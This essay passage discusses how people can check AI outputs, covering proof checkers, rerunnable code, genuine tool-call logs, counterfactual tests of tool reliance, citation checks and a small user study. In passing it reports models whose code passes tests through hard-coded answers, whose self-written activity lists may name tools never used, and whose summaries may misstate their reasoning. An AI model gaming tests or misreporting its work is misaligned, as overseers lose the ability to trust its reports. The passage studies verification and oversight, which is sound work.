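In mathematics, some uses of a model's output depend little on whether its reasoning chain is faithful. Experts can judge a proof for the unit distance problem by reading it, even if the published summary misrepresents how the model found it. When asked whether OpenAI's model had used Lean, a formal proof checker, Bubeck replied that humans don't use it when they reason. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus does rely on Lean, so its users don't need an expert to check every inference. Neither kind of proof shows whether the model reasoned its way to the idea or recalled something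 similar from its training data.

Code lets a reader repeat the work. If the model in the min() puzzle had used a program for its fourth step, the output would have been 25,913, and anyone could have rerun the program to confirm it. But the model could still have copied the number wrongly into the next line. A program can also pass its tests without solving the problem, like the code with hard-coded answers that Mang and colleagues mention.

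Richards and colleagues argue that tool-using agents leave a better record than a written reasoning chain, because the system actually carried out the logged steps. Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguish a model's internal tokens from its tool calls. A call must be in a form the tool can interpret, and it can have irreversible effects.

A log of tool calls can serve as a verifiable record only if it comes from the software that runs the tools. A model's own list of what it did is generated text, and could include a calculator that doesn't exist. Even a genuine log doesn't show whether the model used a tool's result. Suppose an agent looks up a bridge's weight limit, gets 40 tonnes from a database and answers 40 tonnes. It may have used the database, or it may have remembered the figure and ignored the result. A tester can find out by rerunning the task with 45 in the database. If the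 answer changes to 45, the agent relied on the lookup. This is much easier than the equivalent test on a chain of thought, because the result enters the model's input at one known point.

Citations are easy to check individually, but a source can exist without being relevant. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy didn't write that paper, but it exists, so a program that only looked up the title would have missed the error.

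A checkable record is also of little use if people don't act on what it shows. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a model's answers about academic papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on its answers did not differ significantly. A study this small could easily miss a moderate change in behaviour. Some participants may also have relied on the answers more because they could see the evidence, while others relied on them less.
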